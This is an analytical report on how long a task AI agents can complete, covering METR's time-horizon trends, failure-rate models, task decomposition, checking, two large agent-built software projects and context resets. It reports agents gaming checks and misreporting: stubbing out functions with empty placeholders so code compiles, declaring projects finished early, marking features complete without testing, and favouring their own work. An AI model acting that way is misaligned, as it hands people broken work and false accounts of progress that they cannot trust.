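The estimated growth rate depends on the period measured. Using the results from the January suite for newer models, METR found that the time horizon doubled every 196 days (about 6.4 months) from 2019 onwards, every 131 days (about 4.3 months) from 2023 onwards and every 89 days (about 2.9 months) from 2024 onwards. The November update's estimate of 3.6 months falls between the last two.

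Part of the apparent speed of growth comes from the choice of tasks. On the old suite, the doubling time was 165 days from 2023 onwards and 109 days from 2024 onwards. Moving to the new suite shortened both by about a fifth. However, both suites show faster growth in the later period, so the new tasks alone are unlikely to account for the acceleration.

*EdgeBench* reports that, on 18 tasks where models had similar scores on their first attempt, the points the best agents gained in two hours doubled about every three months between September 2025 and April 2026. This agrees well with METR's recent figures, but it measures score gains rather than the length of tasks agents can complete. Scores can't go above 100, so these gains can't keep doubling, and a two-hour test can't show whether agents also got better at using the tenth or fiftieth hour.

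Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also found an acceleration, mainly in programming and mathematics. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose results are harder to check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that AI is already falling behind the trend on real work, because the length of tasks that AI completed inside OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend would suggest.

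### From 16 hours to a month

Going from a 16-hour horizon to a one-month horizon of 167 hours takes log2(167/16) ≈ 3.4 doublings. That is about 12 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months, and about 24 if each takes the original seven. Counted from METR's May 2026 entry for Claude Mythos Preview, a one-month horizon would arrive between spring 2027 and spring 2028. The trend in the 2025 paper pointed to about 2030.

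The result depends as much on the starting point as on the rate. The table below shows the same calculation for both ends of the interval that METR gave for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Starting horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 5.1 | 18 months | 35 months |
| 16 hours | 3.4 | 12 months | 24 months |
| 66 hours | 1.3 | 5 months | 9 months |

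Forecasts therefore range from five months to almost three years, even assuming the curve still holds at that length. Better measurements of current models on long tasks would narrow the range considerably.

All these dates are for a success rate of 50%. METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6 implies an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes, which is 7.2 doublings short of a month. METR says that 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates. If that continues, an 80% horizon of one month would come about 26 months after that model at the faster rate and 50 months after it at the slower one. METR thinks its 80% figures may be somewhat too low, but raising the starting point by 20% would bring these dates forward by only one or two months. Someone who wants a good chance that a month-long task will be completed would therefore have to wait much longer than the headline forecast.

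### The case for faster than exponential growth

With exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. Kwa thinks there is a good argument that doublings will eventually get shorter. An AI that could do any intellectual work a person can do would do at least as well as a person on tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals never becomes infinite, so if such an AI is possible, growth must speed up before it arrives.

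The argument for acceleration assumes that people have an infinite horizon. But people abandon or fail many long projects, and an AI exactly as good as people would fail many too. The argument also doesn't establish when the acceleration would begin, so it could be well after horizons pass one month.

AI could also speed up the research that produces better AI. METR examined this at Anthropic, and Newsroom America reports that it found a possible doubling of the pace of AI progress there. METR writes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't check the result, which covers only one company.

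In the 2025 paper, METR compared the exponential trend with a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a definite date, and found that the exponential fitted much better. The comparison included no models released after March 2025, so it predates most of the growth described here. METR has also said it sees no sign of a slowdown.

The choice between these curves makes little difference to when horizons reach one month (167 hours). If the first doubling from 16 hours takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, they reach it after about 11 months. If each takes 10% more time, they reach it after about 14. The difference becomes much larger later on. After 36 months, the horizon is infinite if doubling times shrink by 10%, but only about a year of human work if they grow by 10%. Kwa notes that in a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, changing this setting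 alone can move the predicted arrival of an AI that fully automates coding from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data for choosing its value.

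## Whether a project is a chain of shorter tasks

A company with a month's work usually splits it into parts. An agent that is good at hour-long tasks might do the same by listing the parts, completing them one at a time, checking each one and combining the results. If this works, the agent wouldn't need a month-long horizon to do the project, only one as long as the hardest part it can't split further.

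The main objection is that the parts of a project depend on each other. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that if projects were just chains of shorter tasks, an AI that could do every one-second task could automate the whole economy, since any job can in principle be split into one-second steps. Epoch AI considers this absurd, because splitting a job makes each piece depend on context from the others and makes it hard to tell which piece caused a failure. Even an email that takes a few minutes to write can depend on a conversation the AI never heard, or on whether the user wants the job being offered.

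METR's tasks alone can't show whether a project is a chain of shorter tasks, because METR leaves out work that splits easily into independent pieces. A project that does split this way may be much easier for agents than its total hours suggest, depending on how quickly errors build up across the pieces and how many of those errors someone catches.

### A constant rate of failure

The simplest account of how errors build up is a constant rate of failure, which the Oxford researcher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He assumed that an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of human task time. The probability of success then halves again and again as tasks get longer, like the amount of a radioactive substance:

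S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here S(t) is the probability of success on a task that takes a human time t, and h is the 50% time horizon, which now acts as a half-life. GPT-5's horizon is 137 minutes, so its risk of failure is about 0.5% per minute. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

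Ord reasons that a long task contains many subtasks, and that failing any one of them means failing the whole. In his model, the chance of success doesn't depend on how the task is divided, so an agent is as likely to complete a 40-hour project as to complete all forty of its one-hour parts. Dividing the work doesn't improve the agent's chances unless someone also catches and repairs the errors.

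For long tasks, this model gives much lower chances of success than METR's logistic curve. It gives GPT-5 a 9% chance on an eight-hour task, compared with 26% on METR's curve. At 40 hours, it gives about 5 in a million, compared with 8 or 9%.

The logistic curve predicts more success on long tasks than a chain of separate tasks would allow. It gives GPT-5 a 67% chance of completing a one-hour task, and at that rate GPT-5 would complete forty in a row about once in 12 million attempts. If the curve is roughly right about 40-hour tasks, they can't be chains in which every hour carries the same risk of failure as a one-hour task. Agents may fix many of their own mistakes, or the long tasks may be easier per hour than the short ones.

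### Which curve fits better

In 2025, Ord drew his curve, which assumes a constant failure rate, over METR's results and judged that it fitted about as well as the other curve, with one fitted number instead of two. He left formal tests for later. If the failure rate were constant, the 50% horizon should be about three times as long as the 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times as long, and for Claude Opus 4.6 it is about ten times as long (12 hours compared with 70 minutes). Agents with a given 50% horizon therefore fail more often on short tasks than a constant rate predicts.

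Hamilton (2026) tested the constant rate by fitting a Weibull curve, a standard tool for risks that change over time. In the notation above, it is

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

If κ is 1, the failure rate is constant, as in Ord's model. If κ is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on, and if κ is above 1, it rises. Hamilton's estimates of κ were below 1 for every AI model, with values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for METR's human baseliners. Ord accepted this result and withdrew his earlier hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

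With κ at 0.6, GPT-5 would have a 23% chance of completing an eight-hour task, close to the logistic figure, but only a 2% chance of completing a 40-hour task. A person with the same 50% horizon and a κ of 0.37 would have a 14% chance at 40 hours. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the logistic curve for another seven. The two curves are nearly the same for tasks of medium difficulty, where most of the data lie, and differ most for very short and very long tasks.

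*On Economics of A(S)I Agents*, a forum post, argues that if an agent's failure rate falls during a task, splitting a long plan among several agents would do worse than letting one agent retry, because each new agent would start again at the high initial rate. This assumes that the shape of the curve shows how the failure rate changes within a task, but Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the curve can't establish that.

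The reason is that tasks differ in how hard they are per minute, as Ord had noted in a footnote in 2025. Suppose that an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and 30 hours on the other half. Its overall success rate would be 51% at two hours, 42% at eight and 20% at 40. The failure rate is constant within each task, but it seems to fall steeply with task length because the only long tasks the agent completes are easy throughout. If a 40-hour project contained 20 hours of each kind of work, the agent would succeed less than once in a trillion attempts.

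Zhao therefore used repeated attempts at the same tasks. Two attempts at a one-hour task give an agent as many minutes in which to fail as one attempt at a two-hour task. If the failure rate is constant within tasks, an agent should succeed twice in a row on a one-hour task about as often as it succeeds once on a two-hour task. The five best models in METR's data from the 2025 suite succeeded twice in a row more often than a constant rate would predict, which suggests that the failure rate rises as a task goes on.

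This result depends on assumptions that Zhao couldn't check, including that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. A task that takes people twice as long may instead be more than twice as hard. With the January 2026 suite, the result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. Neither dataset gave evidence of a falling failure rate, so the argument for keeping a project with one agent loses its main support. But METR's data can't show whether an agent halfway through a 40-hour project is more or less likely to fail in the next hour than it was at the start.

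### Errors in long execution

A more direct way to study this is to make the same task longer. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. At each step, a model looked up a word and added its number to a running total. The instructions contained the whole plan and all the knowledge needed, so models could fail only by carrying out the plan incorrectly.

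If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and the model never corrects a mistake, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row, and at 99.9% that number rises to 693. A small gain in accuracy on short tasks can therefore greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can complete.

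Accuracy per step fell as the task went on. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first step, but without written reasoning even the best of the smaller ones, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 steps without an error. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of the models' earlier answers. The more errors they inserted, the more often the models made new ones at step 100. Much larger models stayed close to perfect when the record was correct, but they too got worse when it contained errors.

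Models trained to reason in writing before they answer didn't have this problem. They were just as accurate at step 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reasoning also let models complete far more steps in a single answer. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% success, while Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one per 10,000 steps.

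These models are more than a year old, so simple slips in carrying out a fixed plan are probably not what limits current agents on long projects. The experiment provides much weaker evidence about other kinds of error, because each step had one correct answer, the model never had to decide what to do next, and no step changed what a later one required. Sinha and colleagues also note that they counted any mistake as final, whereas agents on real tasks can often go back and fix their mistakes.

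For models that don't reason first, deleting the earlier record reduced the errors. That supports giving each part of a project to an agent with a fresh context window. But in the *EdgeBench* comparison described above, one continuous 12-hour run beat the best of six fresh two-hour attempts, so a long record can also contain useful information.

### What checking can achieve

Whether it makes sense to divide a project into shorter tasks depends mostly on checks between the parts. Suppose a project has twenty parts, an agent gets each one right 80% of the time, and a single faulty part ruins the result. If each part is as long as Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon, about 70 minutes, the whole project would take a human about 23 hours. The table gives the chance that all twenty parts are right.

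| Checking | Each part right | Whole project right |
|---|---|---|
| One try, no check | 80% | 1% |
| Up to three tries, perfect check | 99.2% | 85% |
| Up to three tries, check misses a quarter of failures | 93.8% | 28% |
| Unlimited tries, same imperfect check | 94.1% | 30% |

With a perfect check, the agent fails at a part only if all three attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.2³, or 0.8%. It needs only 1.24 attempts per part on average. The imperfect check misses a quarter of the 20% of attempts that fail, so each attempt has an 80% chance of being correct, a 15% chance of being a failure that the check catches, and a 5% chance of being a failure that it misses. The chance of ending up with a correct part is then 0.8 × (1 + 0.15 + 0.15²), or 93.8%. More retries hardly help, because they can correct only the failures that the check catches.

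A check that catches three-quarters of all failures still leaves about 6% of the accepted parts faulty. Over twenty parts, that is enough to make a project usually fail when it would otherwise usually succeed. In that case, improving the check helps much more than making more attempts.

The table also assumes that each retry has the same 80% chance as the first attempt, but an agent's repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian observed that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts in METR's data were either all successes or all failures, while independent attempts would have given about 60%. In the extreme case, the agent can always do 80% of the parts and never the other 20%. Retries would then be useless, and the chance of completing the project would stay at 1% even with a perfect check. Someone else would have to do the parts the agent can't,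 though the check would show which ones those are.

### Passing tests and acceptable work

Software is usually checked with automatic tests. METR has twice compared test results with the judgement of human reviewers. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 real issues from two large open-source programs, and its code passed the maintainers' own tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its changes by hand and found none that a maintainer could have accepted as it stood.

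Only four of those 15 changes had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had formatting problems, three had poor documentation, and one didn't do what the issue required. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make each one acceptable. The original maintainers had spent an average of 1.3 hours per issue, so the repairs would take about a third as long as doing the work by hand.

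In a second, much larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, most of which had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. They also reviewed some human-written changes that the projects had adopted, and accepted only 68% of them. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. METR scaled the AI results by the 68% figure to allow for differences of opinion among reviewers, and still concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that pass the tests.

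Some of these rejections were for poor style, and others were for breaking other code or not fixing the problem. METR doesn't take the result as proof of a basic limit. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, and better instructions might prevent many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the rejection rate may have changed a lot since then.

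A rejection rate of one half is less serious than it looks next to the 6% in the example, because the two figures measure different things. A badly formatted change adds work to the project but doesn't make the next part fail. If twenty changes like those in the 2025 study all passed their tests, a person would need about nine hours to repair them, compared with 26 hours to write them by hand. A change that breaks other code is much more dangerous, because agents may build on it for days before anyone notices.

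### Whether very long tasks exist

Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence in early 2026 that the time horizon concept may start to break down once tasks take several weeks of full-time work. A one-hour debugging task is hard to divide between people because each action depends on everything before it. A simple browser game that takes a day to write is a little easier to divide, but whoever writes the rules soon needs to know how the graphics work. A month-long project is often quite easy to divide. For example, two people building an online shop can work on the checkout and the inventory pages at the same time.

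Cotra suspects that most software projects that would take one person many months are collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. If that were entirely true, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Some would act as managers and assign tasks to the others, and all would keep good records.

She doubts that this will fully work. People on a team benefit from understanding the whole project in a way that a list of tickets can't convey, and dividing a six-month project well enough that nobody needs that understanding might take two months. On that guess, dividing the work would cut the time horizon an agent needs from six months to two, a difference of 1.6 doublings. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, as they have recently, agents could do such a project about six months earlier than if they had to do it in one piece.

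One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested that the calendar time a large team would need is a better measure of difficulty than the time one person would need. The two are nearly the same for METR's tasks, which mostly take less than 20 hours, but they could diverge quickly for longer work. If difficulty depends on team time, a modest gain in ability could take an agent from projects that would take one person a month to projects that would take one person a year. Time horizons would then rise sharply, even though the agent had become only a little better at work that can't be divided among people.

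Adam Scholl (2025), in *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, doubts that horizon length is a coherent quantity, because tasks are hard in ways that have no common unit. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. Scholl also argues that tasks with automatic scoring are unusually easy for AI, because someone must already know exactly what a solution looks like and developers can train models on the same criteria.

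Some readers replied that the trend could predict well without a theory behind it. One compared it to scaling laws, which relate the size of a model's training to its accuracy in predicting text, and which researchers use without fully understanding them. Scholl accepts that strange measures are sometimes useful, but thinks the evidence for this one is weak. METR's finding that agents improved about equally fast on messy and clean tasks is some evidence against his view. Epoch AI cites an example from Tamay Besiroglu that supports it. A similar analysis of chess would have given the computers of the early 1990s time horizons of hours or days, which would have indicated nothing about their ability to do other work.

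Scholl's objection matters more for projects than for single tasks. A project is likely to contain several kinds of difficulty, and an agent can handle most of them very well and still get stuck on one. An average over many tasks doesn't show which one that will be.

### Two large software projects

Several people have now used agents to complete software projects far longer than any measured horizon. The best documented is the port of Bun, a program for running and packaging JavaScript. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes moving Bun's 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. He supervised up to 64 copies of an unreleased Anthropic model at once, at a cost of about $165,000. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun.

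He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, or roughly 6,000 hours. METR's highest measured horizon that month was 16 hours. On a logistic curve with GPT-5's slope, a model with that horizon would have less than a 1% chance of completing a 6,000-hour task. But Bun consisted of 1,448 files, so the work averages about four human hours per file, well within the horizon.

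The port was unusually well specified and easy to test. Sumner wanted a mechanical translation with as few changes in behaviour as possible, so the old program defined what the new one should do. Bun's existing test suite made more than a million checks and worked unchanged on the Rust version. The work was also easy to divide, first by file, then by groups of files that wouldn't compile, and finally by failing test.

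Sumner made the main decisions, such as translating everything at once and leaving improvements for later. He spent about three hours working out with the model how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and tried the process on three files before starting on the rest. For most of the 11 days, he read the agents' output and changed their instructions when something went wrong. At one point, agents were overwriting each other's work. Later, they got code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty placeholders, a failure that a weak check would miss. Two agents also reviewed each change. They were told to look for faults, and saw the new code but not the reasoning behind it.

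According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents translated the files in about two days, but none of the translated code compiled. Much of the remaining time went into making the parts work together. Sumner merged the new version once it passed the whole test suite on all six platforms, with no tests removed. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code has used the new version since June, and that hardly anyone noticed the change.

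Agents had less to start from in another project, writing a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini set 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write one for the programming language C, without internet access. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux operating system for three types of processor and passes 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites.

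Carlini gave the agents broad design requirements and left the details to them. No agent acted as manager, and each one chose a task, marked it as taken and worked on it. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, because he found that the agents would solve the wrong problem unless the tests were nearly perfect. When new features kept breaking old ones, he added stricter automatic checks.

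This division of labour failed when the agents reached Linux. Until then, each could take a different failing test or small program. Building Linux was a single large task, so all 16 agents ran into the same fault, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by building most of Linux with GCC, an established C compiler, and only a random selection of files with the new compiler. If the result failed, the fault had to involve one of the selected files, so agents could search for different faults at the same time. Even then, some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, which checking single files would not have found.

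Carlini had in effect split one long search for bugs into many short ones, which he could do only because a working compiler already existed to compare against. An engineer who spends 40 hours looking for a fault in a new program has no working version to compare it with.

The agents also got stuck on one fairly small part. To start Linux on ordinary PCs, a compiler has to produce some 16-bit code that fits into 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so the finished version uses GCC for this step. Carlini tried hard to fix this and other limitations, with only partial success, and new features and repairs often broke things that already worked. Better checks can detect such damage, but someone still has to find a design that avoids it. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. In Willison's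 (2026) summary of the review, Lattner argues that AI is automating implementation, including much of the translating and rewriting of programs, which makes design and judgement more important.

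## Keeping project state across sessions

Carlini's agents needed nearly 2,000 sessions to build their compiler. A language model remembers nothing from one session to the next, so an agent starting a new session has to work out from files what has happened so far. Any project that outgrows a context window has this problem. An agent's success on such a project depends partly on how much of the project state survives between sessions. Project state is everything a worker must know to continue correctly: what is finished, which decisions stand and why, and what is still pending.

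### What happens when the context window fills up

During a session, the scaffold keeps a record of the instructions, the model's reasoning, its commands and their output. The model reads this record before each action, and each action adds to it. In *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (2026), Isabella He notes that models recall details less accurately as the record grows, so a model can start to misremember details well before its context window is full.

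Eventually the scaffold has to free space in the context window. Inspect, a program for testing AI agents, does this by default once the record fills 90% of the window, according to documentation from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). A scaffold can delete old material, such as the output of early commands. It can have a model summarise the record and let the agent continue from the summary, which developers call compaction. It can also clear the window and start a new agent with notes from the last one. Each of these is a context reset, in which the agent loses working text and continues from something shorter.

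After a reset, the agent reads the original instructions and the summary or notes. It looks through the files and the version history, which lists each change with its date and a short comment. Then it runs the program and its tests to find out what works, and decides what to do next.

Code survives this process exactly, and the agent can get test results back by running the tests again. Other knowledge leaves no trace in the files unless someone writes it down. If an agent tries an approach that fails and then deletes it, the code doesn't show that it was ever tried. The code shows which design the agent chose, but seldom why. A constraint that a client mentioned in passing may exist only in the lost text. A summary can also easily drop doubt, turning "probably the cache" into "the cache".

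*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, points out that coding agents work on files under version control, but their memory systems don't use it. An agent can therefore undo a bad edit to the code, but a bad summary in its memory may replace the only record of what happened.

### A lost constraint

Suppose an agent builds an order system for a small shop in three sessions. In the first session, the owner mentions that the warehouse's old software accepts only six-character order numbers, such as 000417. The agent stores order numbers as text, which keeps the leading zeros, and its tests pass. In its summary, the agent writes that order numbers are text but leaves out the reason.

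In the second session, the agent adds a working monthly sales report. The new summary no longer mentions order numbers, because the report doesn't depend on how the system stores them.

In the third session, the owner asks for faster searches. The agent finds a text column that contains only digits and converts it to numbers, a standard improvement. It updates the tests to match, and they all pass. But the conversion removes leading zeros, so order 000417 becomes order 417, and the next morning the warehouse rejects every order.

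A reviewer who saw only the third session would probably approve it. The code from the first two sessions was right, and the third session's edit was wrong only because it conflicted with a message from the first. A benchmark that set these three jobs as separate tasks, each with complete instructions, could give the agent full marks on the first two and would catch the error in the third only if that task's instructions repeated the warehouse's rule. Writing the rule down in one sentence, or adding a test for six characters with a comment explaining it, would probably have prevented the mistake.

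*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind. A program contained two interchangeable login modules. The team had approved only one, but nothing in the code showed which. One session recorded the decision, and a new session then had to choose a module. Agents without access to that record chose the wrong module every time, while agents with access never did. The result was the same for a leading model and a smaller one, Anthropic's Haiku, in five trials each. The experiment is tiny and its design almost guarantees the outcome, but it shows that a stronger model can't work out a fact that its files don't contain.

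### Progress files, task lists and separate agents

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* set out a widely copied method for work that spans many context windows. An initialiser agent runs once and turns a short request, such as one to copy a well-known web application, into a set of files. According to notes on the post on the website *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, these are a script that sets up the working environment, a progress file, a list of more than 200 features and a first entry in the version history.

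A coding agent does the rest of the work, one session at a time. It reads the progress file and the version history, picks one unfinished feature, builds it and tests it in a web browser as a user would. It then saves the change to the version history and marks the feature as passing. That mark is the only part of the feature list it may edit, so it can't remove a requirement that turns out to be difficult.

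A summary of the post, also titled *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, describes the failures that led to this design. Agents tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway, leaving broken code without an explanation. Agents in later sessions saw that much had already been built and declared the project finished. Agents also marked features as complete without testing them properly. Working on one feature per session limits the damage from a sudden reset, and the feature list shows a new agent how much work is left.

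The method needs little software. Osmani writes in *Long-running Agents* that a developer can build a basic version in an evening. But the method preserves only what someone puts in the files. The initialiser would have saved the warehouse's rule if the owner had stated it in the original request. A rule that comes up during the work survives only if the agent recognises its importance and writes it down.

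Anthropic revised the method in *Harness design for long-running application development* (March 2026). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had tended to finish work hastily when it seemed to be approaching the end of its context window, which Anthropic calls context anxiety. Compaction didn't fix this, because the same agent carried on with a shortened record, so Anthropic cleared the window between sessions instead. The next model, Claude Opus 4.5, largely didn't do this. Anthropic then let the agent work in one continuous session with automatic compaction, and later described the forced restarts as "dead weight".

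The revised method also divides the work among three agents that communicate through files. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, a generator writes the code, and an evaluator clicks through the running program and reports faults. Before each stage, the generator and the evaluator agree in writing on what will count as finished. Anthropic separated the generator from the evaluator because agents tend to praise their own work. The evaluator was also too lenient at first and needed several rounds of adjustment.

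Anthropic compared this arrangement with a single agent by asking each to build a program for making video games. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but its games didn't respond to the player. The three agents' program worked, but cost more than 20 times as much to produce. This was one comparison, judged by the person who designed the arrangement, so it can't separate the effect of better memory from that of extra checking. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, Anthropic also dropped the division into stages, and found that the evaluator helped only on work near the limit of what the model could do alone.

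Another approach is to keep everything. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a system that stores a complete log of the session outside the context window, where the agent can reread any part of it. Anthropic keeps the full log because nobody can be sure, when summarising, which details later work will need. With such a log, the shop owner's message would still exist in the third session, but the agent would have to suspect that there was a reason for storing digits as text before it looked for the message.

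### The same task with and without a reset

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how a reset affects an agent's performance on tasks it can otherwise do. They collected 200 tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts: 79 web searches for obscure facts, 96 software repairs and 25 office jobs. They interrupted a successful run of each task a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through, and had a model summarize the record of the work in about a tenth of its length. The agent then continued with the original instructions, the summary and the files as they stood. It could take only as many further actions as the successful run had needed.

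The agent finished an average of 56.7% of the tasks across twelve models that wrote the summaries. It finished 68.5% when the best of these models, Claude Opus 5, wrote the summaries. The average success rate was about 74% on software repairs, 43% on searches and 32% on office jobs.

For the software repairs, Chen and colleagues also tested the agent without any summary. It either started again from the original files or continued from the files as they stood at the reset.

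| Point of the reset | Original files, no summary | Current files, no summary | Current files and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 48.5% | 66.7% | 64.0% |
| One half | 35.5% | 58.1% | 72.7% |
| Three quarters | 15.6% | 71.9% | 86.1% |

The limit on actions was clearly tight. An agent that started over with a limit of three-quarters of the actions used in a successful run finished fewer than half of the tasks, although it had solved all of them three times before. Much of the drop from 100% to 56.7% may therefore come from the limit. Some tasks would also have failed on a fourth attempt without any reset.

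The summaries were also very short. The records of the software repairs averaged 2,300 to 5,500 tokens at the reset, so a summary one-tenth as long would be a few hundred tokens. At the same ratio, an agent that had filled a 200,000-token window could keep 20,000 tokens.

Comparisons within a row are more reliable, since every agent there had the same number of actions left. Late in a repair, the current files alone raised success from 16% to 72%, and the summary added another 14 points. Early on, the summary didn't help. In searches, by contrast, success fell from 53% after an early reset to 35% after a late one. An agent resuming a repair can find the earlier work in the code, but the findings of a search exist only in the record, so an agent that writes its findings into files as it goes should lose much less.

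Chen and colleagues also compared the summaries in failed runs with the original records. When a summary left out something critical, the agent was 18 percentage points more likely to repeat finished work. Summaries that presented a guess as settled were more common in runs that ended early (57%) than in runs that used up their actions (46%). The second error is worse for a long project because repeated work takes extra time, while a guess treated as settled can carry over into the next part unnoticed.

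Agents with more room for retries often recovered. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 1,050 simulated business tasks, in areas such as finance and logistics, where later steps use the results of earlier ones. Steps that needed an earlier result passed their first check 84.5% of the time when the result was still in the context window and 77.2% of the time when compaction had removed it. After retries, the rates were 91.8% and 89.8%, but the agents without the result needed twice as many additional checks. Unlike the agent in the shop example, these agents could look up earlier results with their tools and learned from the checks when something was wrong.

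In the same study, runs with compaction met 71% of their goals on average, compared with 37% for runs without it. Liu and colleagues warn that this doesn't show that compaction helps, because an agent that gives up early never fills its context window and so never triggers compaction. Giving up was common on the largest tasks. Among failed runs on those tasks in which the agent submitted a final answer, 54% had met less than a quarter of the goals and used less than half of the allowed tool calls, versus 2.4% on the smallest tasks.

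Compaction loses some information, but for a model with a small context window, continuing without it can be worse. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026) compared small models on the same software tasks with and without compaction. On long sessions, compaction raised the success rate from 41.2% to 52.9%. The gain disappeared under a 45-minute time limit, possibly because summarising takes time.

### Memory from one session to the next

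Many agent benchmarks cover only a single session, as *Momento* (2026) points out. Memory tests often just ask a model to recall facts, and *VibeMemBench* (2026) argues that recall alone doesn't show whether an experience helps an agent repair a program. A better test gives an agent work that it can complete only by using what happened earlier.

*DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) builds such a test from sequences of three sessions on the same program. For example, in one of the first two sessions, a reviewer says that all future exports from a module must carry a particular marker, a random string that appears in neither the instructions nor the files of the third session. Automatic tests then check whether the third session's code uses that exact string.

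Agents made 180 attempts at the third session under each of four conditions. Without memory, they passed 21. With a word-for-word log of earlier events, they passed 82, and with a system that also sorted its contents by type and removed outdated entries, they passed 83. With Mem0, a commercial memory service that Singh set to store text unchanged, they passed 97. Singh doesn't treat Mem0's lead as proof that it is better, because the lead didn't hold up under every method of analysis.

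Keeping a plain log therefore roughly quadrupled the number of passes, and the more elaborate system added almost nothing. Every task depends on a hidden fact, so the results don't measure how often ordinary projects depend on one. Agents with a memory still failed about half the time. Some tasks also require the agent to notice that a recent change has made an old fact false, or that a reviewer's comment applies to only one module. An agent that follows an outdated rule from memory can do more damage than one that remembers nothing.

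### Building on earlier code

An agent keeps its code after a reset, so the quality of that code affects its later work. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on extending their own programs, using 36 problems with 196 stages in all. At each stage, an agent received a new specification and its files from the previous stage, but not the earlier conversation. One problem begins with a program that searches Python code. The agent then has to add support for two more programming languages, structural search, automatic corrections and finally another three languages. An agent that built everything around Python at the start has to rewrite much of the program later.

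None of the 15 models completed every stage of any problem. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of stages. This standard is strict because the tests from earlier stages still count, so one early mistake can make every later stage fail. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of stages when only the new tests counted, and 66.8% when only the tests of the main functions counted. Agents never saw the tests, so they had to guess how to handle unusual cases. Over the course of a problem, the average pass rate on the main functions fell from 64.6% to 35.5%, and the cost per stage more than doubled.

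Orlanski and colleagues also measured how far a program's complexity had piled up in a few functions, the named blocks that make up a program. They gave each function a mass:

mass = C × √L

Here C is the function's cyclomatic complexity, roughly the number of independent paths through it, and L is its number of lines. They measure erosion as the share of total mass in functions where C is above 10. Suppose a program has one function with 20 paths and 100 lines, and ten functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have 20 each, so erosion is 50%. Anyone who changes such a program will often have to edit the large function, where a mistake can affect many cases at once.

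Erosion increased in 77% of the agents' runs and averaged 68%. In 473 human-written Python projects, it increased in 53% and averaged 34%. In one run, an agent added each new option to the program's main function instead of creating separate functions, and the main function grew from 38 lines to 240. Instructions to avoid bad habits produced cleaner code at the start, but the code then usually got worse at about the same rate as without them. The instructions also slightly reduced the share of stages passed.

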